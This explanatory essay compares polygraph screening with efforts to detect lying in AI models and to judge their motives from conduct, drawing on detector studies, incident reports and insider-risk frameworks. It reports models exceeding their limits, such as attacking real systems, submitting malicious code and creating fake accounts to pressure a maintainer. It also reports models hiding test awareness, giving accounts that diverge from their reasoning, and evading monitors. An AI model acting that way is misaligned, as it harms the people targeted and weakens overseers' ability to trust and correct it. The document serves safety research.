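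In July 2026, reports emerged that the United States was rationing missile interceptors after months of fighting Iran. The New York Times then reported that about 50 members of the Joint Staff had to take polygraph tests in the search for the source, according to The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* confirmed from its own sources that some of the highest-ranking officers had taken the tests, though the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, had not. The Pentagon declined to discuss the investigation.

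This use is easier to defend than routine screening, because examiners can ask about a known leak. But if exactly one of the 50 was the source, and the test has the same 22 percent error rate as before, about 11 innocent people would fail, and each person who failed would have only about a 1 in 15 chance of being the leaker. If the source worked elsewhere, everyone who failed would be innocent. Drawing on 27 years at the CIA, O'Neill (2026) warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that the tests can make results seem more certain than they are.

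The Pentagon had tried something similar in January 1982, after The Washington Post reported that President Reagan's military programme might cost $750 billion more than planned. About 25 senior officials took tests, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but the Pentagon did not find the source that month, Halloran reported. John Tillson, a personnel manager, failed three tests. The Pentagon decided to fire him but then chose to reprimand him instead, according to The Washington Post's *Pentagon Decides Just to Reprimand Suspected Leaker* (1982).

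George Wilson, who wrote the story, later said publicly that Tillson was not his source. Reporters have reasons to protect their sources, but if Wilson was telling the truth, the polygraph wrongly implicated the same man three times. Tillson kept his job and was later recommended for an outstanding service award, according to *Justice Dept. Probing Fired Defense Official*.

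## How well do lie detectors for AI models work?

When researchers tell an AI model to lie, current detectors usually detect the lie. They do much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained to detect, and on models that researchers have trained to lie. Researchers can rerun a model, build one that lies and read its internal activity, which they cannot do with a job applicant. But they often cannot be sure that a model's false statement is a lie.

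### What it means for a model to lie

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers usually count a statement as a lie if the model's other answers or its internal activity suggest that it does not hold the statement to be true. For example, if a model reliably answers that Paris is the capital of France, but answers "Lyon" when its instructions give it a reason to mislead the user, then "Lyon" is a lie. If the model always answers "Lyon", it is wrong but not lying.

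Researchers disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count as a lie any false statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

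Researchers also disagree about whether role-play can count as lying. When a model asked to play a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts the statement as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could mislead a reader just as badly. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, who is not trying to fool the audience. Whether a detector is right to flag the statement therefore depends on which definition is used.

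Belief is hard to define for an AI model. Smith and colleagues hold that a model believes something to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict its behaviour. Some philosophers also require the model to have an internal representation of the belief.

### How the detectors work

Black-box methods use only a model's output. The simplest is to ask the model whether it lied, but models can confess falsely, as people do. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, 160 questions about four kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed in 31 answers.

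A 2023 method by Pacchiardi and colleagues uses follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie:

1. The researchers collect answers that they know to be honest or false.
2. After each answer, they ask the model the same 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.
3. For each question, they record how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the model's reply.
4. They train a classifier to tell from those 50 numbers whether the original answer was a lie.

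Another black-box method uses a second language model as a judge, which reads the conversation and rates how likely it is that the first model lied. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the judge can read that too.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that the model calculates as it processes each word. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train one. They take a simple statement, such as one about blue whales, and feed it to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They record the activity both times, leaving out the last five word fragments so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe then learns a weight for each number, and scores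 new answers with the formula

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

where each *h* is one number from the model's activity, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. An answer that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a lie.

Cooney and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their probe reads the model's activity as it answers "yes" or "no" to "Did you lie?", so it may detect a lie even when the answer is "no".

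### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models of very different sizes. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then gave the model a reason to be honest or to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct order. Lies were generally easier to detect in more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to lie. One kind of model treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately failed mathematics questions in English. Each model mentioned its secret in its written reasoning and denied it in its answer.

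The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The figures for models told to lie are medians.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the written reasoning | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
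| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge had an advantage on the trained models because the researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed what it believed. The judge is much weaker without such reasoning. It scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing before it answers, even when the researchers had told the model to lie.

The threshold explains part of the probes' failure. Cooney and colleagues set it so that each probe flagged 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests. At that threshold, the probe on the answer itself was hardly better than guessing on the trained models. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning it scored a lie above an honest answer about three-quarters of the time, but the threshold was wrong for these models.

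Small errors in setting a threshold can also make a detector look much better than it is. An earlier team had reported that its probe caught 96 percent of lies in a role-play test, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and the share of lies caught fell to 73 percent when they corrected it.

### Do detectors work on new kinds of lie?

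Three studies compared probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on with probes trained on something else. Natarajan and colleagues used ten collections of lies and honest answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on models that had been instructed to deceive, then tested them on lies told for other reasons. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained probes on one collection at a time and tested them on the others.

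| Study | AUC on the kind of lie used in training | AUC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.99 in nine of ten collections | 0.69 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Al Zami and colleagues (Llama) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A model's internal activity usually contains enough information to distinguish one known kind of lie from honest answers. But most of what a probe learns about one kind of lie does not carry over to others. Software trained to detect lies in human statements has a similar weakness.

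In Natarajan and colleagues' study, the standard probe averaged 0.69, with scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.98. It did best on a game in which the instructions told the model to lie, and worst on questions about known facts that put pressure on the model to lie. In one of those cases, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The best single probe averaged only 0.72.

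Choosing the best probe for each collection raised the score to 0.80, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they wrote new examples of 16 kinds of deception, and the probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16. An organisation that knows which kinds of deception it is worried about can therefore benefit from training probes for them.

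The hardest lies in these studies come from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. Its seven collections contain 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. According to Al Zami and colleagues, standard probes performed near chance on most collections when the threshold allowed 1 percent false alarms on ordinary answers. A judge model did best overall, but it could not detect lies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, because an honest model that did not know the answer might use the same words.

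### What are the probes detecting?

Probes often rely on something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues showed this with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. On Llama, most of the earlier probes separated false answers from true ones well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94.

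However, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same instruction, the AUC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning the probe usually gave the true answer a higher dishonesty score than the false one.

Another test separated honesty from obedience. The researchers asked a model to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a true answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the true answers as more dishonest, and the exception had ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests.

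Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that obeying an instruction no longer always meant telling the truth. It scored 0.98 on the character test, even when both answers followed the same instruction. This is a large improvement, but the test used short answers to factual questions, and other misleading patterns probably remain. On one newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for such patterns but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

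Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid training on lies. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, then calculated the difference in average internal activity between the two groups. They scored answers by how far they lay in this "persona direction". On three of the four models, this method worked better on unfamiliar lies than probes trained on one collection did. On Llama, its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.73 for those probes. It failed on Qwen, a model from Alibaba. For denials of knowledge, the method mostly responded to the wording and flagged nearly every "I do not know", true or false.

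To detect false denials, the same researchers wrote 60 questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one had recorded. They put the same denial after every question and used the difference in the models' activity between the two sets as a "knowledge direction". They tested it on Llama's replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The AUC was 0.79, while 97.5 percent of randomly chosen directions scored 0.73 or less. The method also worked on Mistral, but only barely on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the method may partly have detected differences between the questions.

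Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a strict threshold. The best caught 47 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Suppose a company used such a detector on a million answers, of which 1,000 were lies. It would catch 470 lies and flag 9,990 honest answers, so only about 1 in 22 flagged answers would be a lie. The same base-rate problem makes polygraph screening so unreliable, but a false alarm about an answer does far less harm than one about an employee because the company could check the answer.

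Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. The AI company Anthropic points out on its research blog that lie detectors score only assertions, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

### Are the examples really lies?

All these scores are reliable only if the researchers labelled the lies correctly. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that there are too few clear examples of strategic deception to show whether any detector can find it. They give three reasons.

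A model may make a false statement by reflex, without planning to mislead anyone. A stick insect misleads predators this way, while a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to the insect. Researchers could call its answers strategic only if they had evidence that it would answer differently if it expected Alice to react differently.

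A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one scenario from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing how it snapped to attention before assuring the President all was well. This is dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but the model may have been writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

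Finally, instructions can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept to that identity even when they tried to make it drop the role. It did not do this when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. A researcher who labels every claim to be Qwen as a lie might therefore mislabel sincere mistakes.

Some labels are wrong for simpler reasons. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model is counted as lying if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one because the user has a harmful purpose. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's examples, it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, but if it is right in even half of those cases, about one in six of the "lies" is mislabelled.

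Studies of human lying have related problems. Volunteers who lie on a researcher's orders, like models told to deceive, are following an instruction and may not resemble someone who has chosen to lie. Field studies of the polygraph often miss guilty people who never confessed. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues could include only lies that the model's reasoning revealed, which leaves out the best-hidden ones.

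In some ways the problem is worse with models. A researcher who tells a student to steal an exam paper and then deny it knows that the student still remembers the theft. Investigators can also guess at a person's motives and look for actions that contradict what the person says. Nobody knows what goals, if any, a model has, and a model that only converses takes no other actions. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying models that carry out tasks, because their actions can contradict their reports.

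They object that nobody can yet check whether a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones. It might, and they do not claim that detection is impossible. This is a strong argument against using a detector to certify that a model is honest. It matters less if a detector only helps auditors decide what to investigate, since they can then look for other evidence of misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that this modest use is plausible, but that high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are out of reach.

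### What can researchers do with models that they cannot do with people?

Researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly and change one detail at a time, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under neutral instructions to establish what the model ordinarily treats as true. So far, repeated questioning has mainly improved labels and exposed probes that detect the wrong thing, but it has also led to better training data. When both answers followed the same character instruction, the new probe scored 0.98 on Llama, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier one. Repetition is less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested.

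Researchers can also build models that tell known lies, but they have to check that each model has learned the lie. Cooney and colleagues asked the models with a secret belief about the user's gender to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on gender. Across this and other unfamiliar tasks, the models acted on the secret belief in 60 percent of cases for one version of Qwen and 78 percent for a newer one. Earlier models of this kind did so less often. Tests on these purpose-built models have shown that results from models told to lie overstated how well detectors work, but the new models have not yet made detectors more accurate. Cooney and colleagues suggest training future detectors on many different models of this kind.

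Reading a model's internal activity has produced the clearest gain in lie detection, though mostly on familiar kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues found that probes with access to a single layer of this activity had an AUC 0.13 higher, on average, than probes that used only the text and the probabilities of its words. Probes with that access reached an AUC of 0.92 with 100 training examples, while those without it reached 0.90 with 3,000. On new kinds of lie, more access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples.

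The research organisation FAR.AI is more hopeful. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that reading a model's internal activity is more promising than black-box monitoring. That may be right if models stop revealing their lies in their written reasoning, which the best black-box detector relies on. Different kinds of lies would also have to leave some common trace in a model's activity, and Smith and colleagues regard that as an open question.

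## Can observed behaviour certify a motive?

Observed behaviour cannot certify a motive on its own. Good conduct is evidence of good motives only to the extent that bad motives would have led to different conduct. A patient spy who knows what his agency checks will behave like a loyal colleague. AI models pose a similar problem because some recognise tests and may behave better during them. But researchers can rerun and inspect a model, so they can learn more from its conduct than from a person's.

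### What a clean record is worth

The value of a clean record depends on a likelihood ratio:

chance that a loyal person has a clean record ÷ chance that a disloyal person has one

Suppose loyal employees never break security rules, while a careless spy has a 20 percent chance each year of breaking one and getting caught. Each clean year then multiplies the odds that an employee is loyal rather than a careless spy by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and ten clean years multiply them by about 9. A patient spy breaks no rule that anyone checks until he copies the files. Until then, he is as likely as a loyal employee to have a clean record, so even many clean years don't change the odds that an employee is loyal rather than a patient spy.

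An agency does not know what share of spies are patient. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a clean record under three assumptions.

| Clean years | All spies are careless | One spy in five is patient | All spies are patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 808 | 5.0 | 1 |

If a share *q* of spies are patient, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *q*, which is 5 in the middle column. If 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, then about 1 in 5,000 employees with thirty clean years is a spy, and nearly all of those spies are patient.

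*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) gives two examples of long careers that misled an agency. Robert Hanssen spied from inside FBI counterintelligence for more than two decades, until the FBI obtained evidence from a Russian source. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union while rising to head the section of Britain's MI6 that worked against Soviet intelligence.

Even if a record reveals someone's past motives, those motives can change, as they did for the many spies who turned after their agencies had vetted them. The person may also never have faced the temptation that would sway them. If no foreign service has ever approached an engineer, her clean record doesn't show whether she would refuse an offer.

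Both gaps exist for AI models too. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that a trustworthy system may change after an organisation starts using it. It may encounter new data, its developers may gradually rewrite its instructions, or an outsider may secretly add others.

### How many clean trials would be enough?

An agency that cannot establish a motive might settle for a limit on how often someone misbehaves. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent confidence limit is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 percent of the time:

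(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent after 100 clean trials, and as high as 0.3 percent after 1,000.

To certify a failure rate below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. An employee who had one real opportunity to betray the agency on each of 250 working days a year would take 12,000 years to complete 3 million trials.

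A thirty-year career without a betrayal would provide 7,500 such trials and an upper limit of 1 in 2,500 on the failure rate. An employee who failed at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of betraying the agency at least once in the next thirty years. Most employees' true rate is surely far lower, but the reason to think so is that betrayal is rare among employees in general, which one person's record cannot establish.

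A developer can run an AI model 3 million times, but the formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, they need 30 million trials to establish the same limit on the failure rate. The trials must also be independent. Running each of 100 scenarios 30,000 times produces 3 million results, but for predicting how the model behaves in a new scenario, the effective sample is closer to 100 and the limit is closer to 3 percent.

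The limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other cases as severe, so the rate was about 1 in 69 million.

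That rate is so low partly because models had an opportunity for misconduct in few of the records. Only 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 hacking-test records in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or 1 in 23,500. The rate was far higher in a challenge for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The three rates cover different models and degrees of misconduct, but they show that a low average reveals little about the situations that matter most.

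### A model that called the attack harmful and continued

In the worst of those runs, in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that explained the attack. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either asked the model about the attack or let it continue its task, using simulated responses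 so it could not harm anyone.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

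An interviewer who relied on Mythos 5's answers would have thought that it understood the rules and would follow them. It failed to follow them, like a job applicant who gives the right answer about handling secrets and later ignores it under pressure. With the model, however, researchers could ask the question and observe the conduct at the same point in the same task.

Anthropic found a similar gap when it reran one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. At one point in the task, the model acknowledged that the target was real in about 11 percent of runs, rising to about 88 percent when it was given stronger evidence. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of runs, roughly the same as before.

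When a blunter notice that the host was live on the public internet appeared immediately before the model's next step, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The position of a warning also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came last, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. This may partly explain why warnings inside AISI's long summary had less effect. If three turns can change what a model does, a test at the start of a long task is weak evidence of how the model will behave at the end.

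### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked someone else, such as a software maintainer. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
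|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be difficult, so it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. Even for Opus 5.5, zero failures in 100 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent in similar ones.

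The scores are also hard to interpret because some models suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it saw as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent score may not reflect what it would do to a real target. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and also behaved much better.

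Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some experimental evidence for training. It gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 extra exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of how badly a model explains away inconvenient evidence, this version averaged 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Training therefore changed the model's behaviour in simulations, but the comparison does not show whether it also changed the model's ability to recognise them.

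Models may also suspect they are being tested without writing it. Graves describes an Anthropic technique that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In safety tests, the translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test more often than they admitted in their answers. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that the technique can produce false explanations. Still, researchers who count only written suspicions, as in the 2 percent figure for Mythos 5, may underestimate how often models suspect a test.

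An answer can also depend on who is expected to read it. Anthropic paused Mythos 5 during its attack and asked whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when it was promised that operators would not read the reply. In separate tests, UK AISI had models continue work in which they had apparently already begun sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning differed from its account to the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Anthropic models, and AISI does not know why.

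### Excess zeal or a hidden motive?

Much of the recorded misconduct looks more like excessive zeal than betrayal. Google DeepMind's auditing study, *Gram* (2026), placed its Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and the study attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning too much role-play and determination to reach a goal. The rate fell to near zero as the simulations became more realistic, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

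The hacking incidents fit the same explanation. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise think that Mythos 5's faulty reasoning probably came from its goal of completing the task, though they call their evidence indirect.

If zeal is the main cause, tests of conduct should work fairly well. An overeager model doesn't hide its misconduct, so it also misbehaves during tests, as Mythos 5 did in 60 percent of AISI's simulations. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio well above 1. But researchers can classify only the incidents they find. A model that hid its misconduct successfully would be missing from the records, just as uncaught spies are missing from PERSEREC's database, so the evidence that zeal is common does not show that hidden motives are rare.

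### How to learn more from conduct

A clean record is better evidence of loyalty if a disloyal person would have had to give up something valuable to keep it. Suppose an officer exposes a foreign spy network when he could easily have protected it. If nearly every loyal officer would do this but only 1 spy in 100 would, the act is close to 100 times as likely from a loyal officer as from a spy. Thirty years of locking the safe at night is much weaker evidence, because a spy loses almost nothing by doing it. Sacrifices are most convincing when the loss would be too great for a disloyal person to accept, since a foreign service may give up a small network in the hope of gaining something bigger. Nobody knows what would count as a sacrifice for an AI model.

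Hidden tests can help because a disloyal employee who cannot tell a test from a real opportunity cannot behave well only during tests. For example, an agency could have an officer pose as a foreign buyer of secrets. This might expose an employee who is looking for a buyer, but an infiltrator who already has a handler has no reason to deal with a stranger.

Developers can avoid the problem of models detecting tests by studying ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding work for misleading claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. Such records are good evidence about common misconduct, but routine work seldom presents the temptations that matter most.

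Long observation can also reveal what a short test misses. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points this out and concludes that developers should rely less on testing before release and more on staged use, monitoring and repeated authorisation.

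An AI model can be copied and retested on the same evidence, which an agency cannot do with an officer. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its attack separately. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems, while the original had clearly identified only about 1 percent as real. The model could recognise the evidence as real, so the context of the task must have affected how it interpreted what it saw.

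But copies share the same faults, so if one copy would leak a file in response to a particular message, the others probably would too. Scale also makes rare failures matter more, because a model that fails once in a million tasks will fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal a bad motive that has not yet affected its conduct, but so far it has provided only clues. Lie-detecting probes lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and Anthropic's inspection of the Mythos 5 incident only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. These clues can help investigators decide which records to examine, but they cannot show that a model has no harmful motive.

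### Applying personnel security to AI

Some security researchers want to treat AI models as a new kind of insider. They disagree about how much of the system used for people applies to models, and about whether a model's motive matters.

Martin and Mercer compare a model's published test results to a CV and suggest that a body such as AISI could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. They discuss four qualities that make a person trustworthy: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI, but that it is less clear what benign intentions would mean. They also argue that apparent deceit may be an unintended result of ambiguous instructions or patterns in the training data. They call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI.

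Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, are more confident in the system for vetting people. The paper, which comes mainly from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, calls the risk from AI models used in government "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by staff. American definitions of insider risk include unwitting harm, so on this view an agency doesn't need to prove that a model intends harm. The paper recommends adapting existing safeguards such as the adjudicative guidelines, continuous vetting and monitoring of computer use. For models, this would mean adversarial tests designed for each use, constant monitoring, and controls that still prevent harm if a model evades both.

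The paper's weak point is its claim that the government has "successfully" dealt with human insiders, because agencies publish no error rates for clearances or continuous vetting. Monitoring and access limits may still be sensible for AI models, but the record with human insiders is little help in judging how well they would work.

Graves is more concerned with intelligence analysis. An AI system that drafts reports decides which evidence to include and how to frame it, so it could distort an agency's conclusions without breaking a rule. She proposes that agencies appoint counterintelligence officers to recheck each system periodically and track what it can access and which reports it has influenced. She also notes that an agency can pause, copy and inspect a model in ways it cannot with a human officer. She thinks an agency that does not use this ability will find that choice hard to defend.

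*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to report evidence about motive, alongside means and opportunity. It suggests using "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, logs of observed misconduct, cases of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and the results of internal inspection. Bad results in any of these would be a reason for concern, but good results are weaker evidence, especially if the model can recognise a honeypot.

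### Is it enough to limit conduct?

An agency may not need to know a subject's motive if it can prevent or quickly stop harmful actions. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. WinBuzzer reports that Google DeepMind plans access limits, monitoring and human review for its internal AI agents, with stricter controls as the measured risk rises.

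These controls can fail too. Anthropic applied several monitors to the records of three incidents. Its newest live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a system that blocks dangerous actions in one of its coding products would have stopped 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and only 7 percent of those by an internal research model.

Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Reading a subject's stated reasons can therefore make a person's or a program's judgement worse.

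Limiting conduct works best when someone can see a harmful act before it takes effect, or can reverse it afterwards. A software company can review a model's code before running it, and a bank can require a second signature on a large payment. Safeguards like these are much less useful against an officer who memorises the names of informants as part of his job. Nobody can see him doing anything wrong until he passes the names on, and by then the agency cannot take them back.
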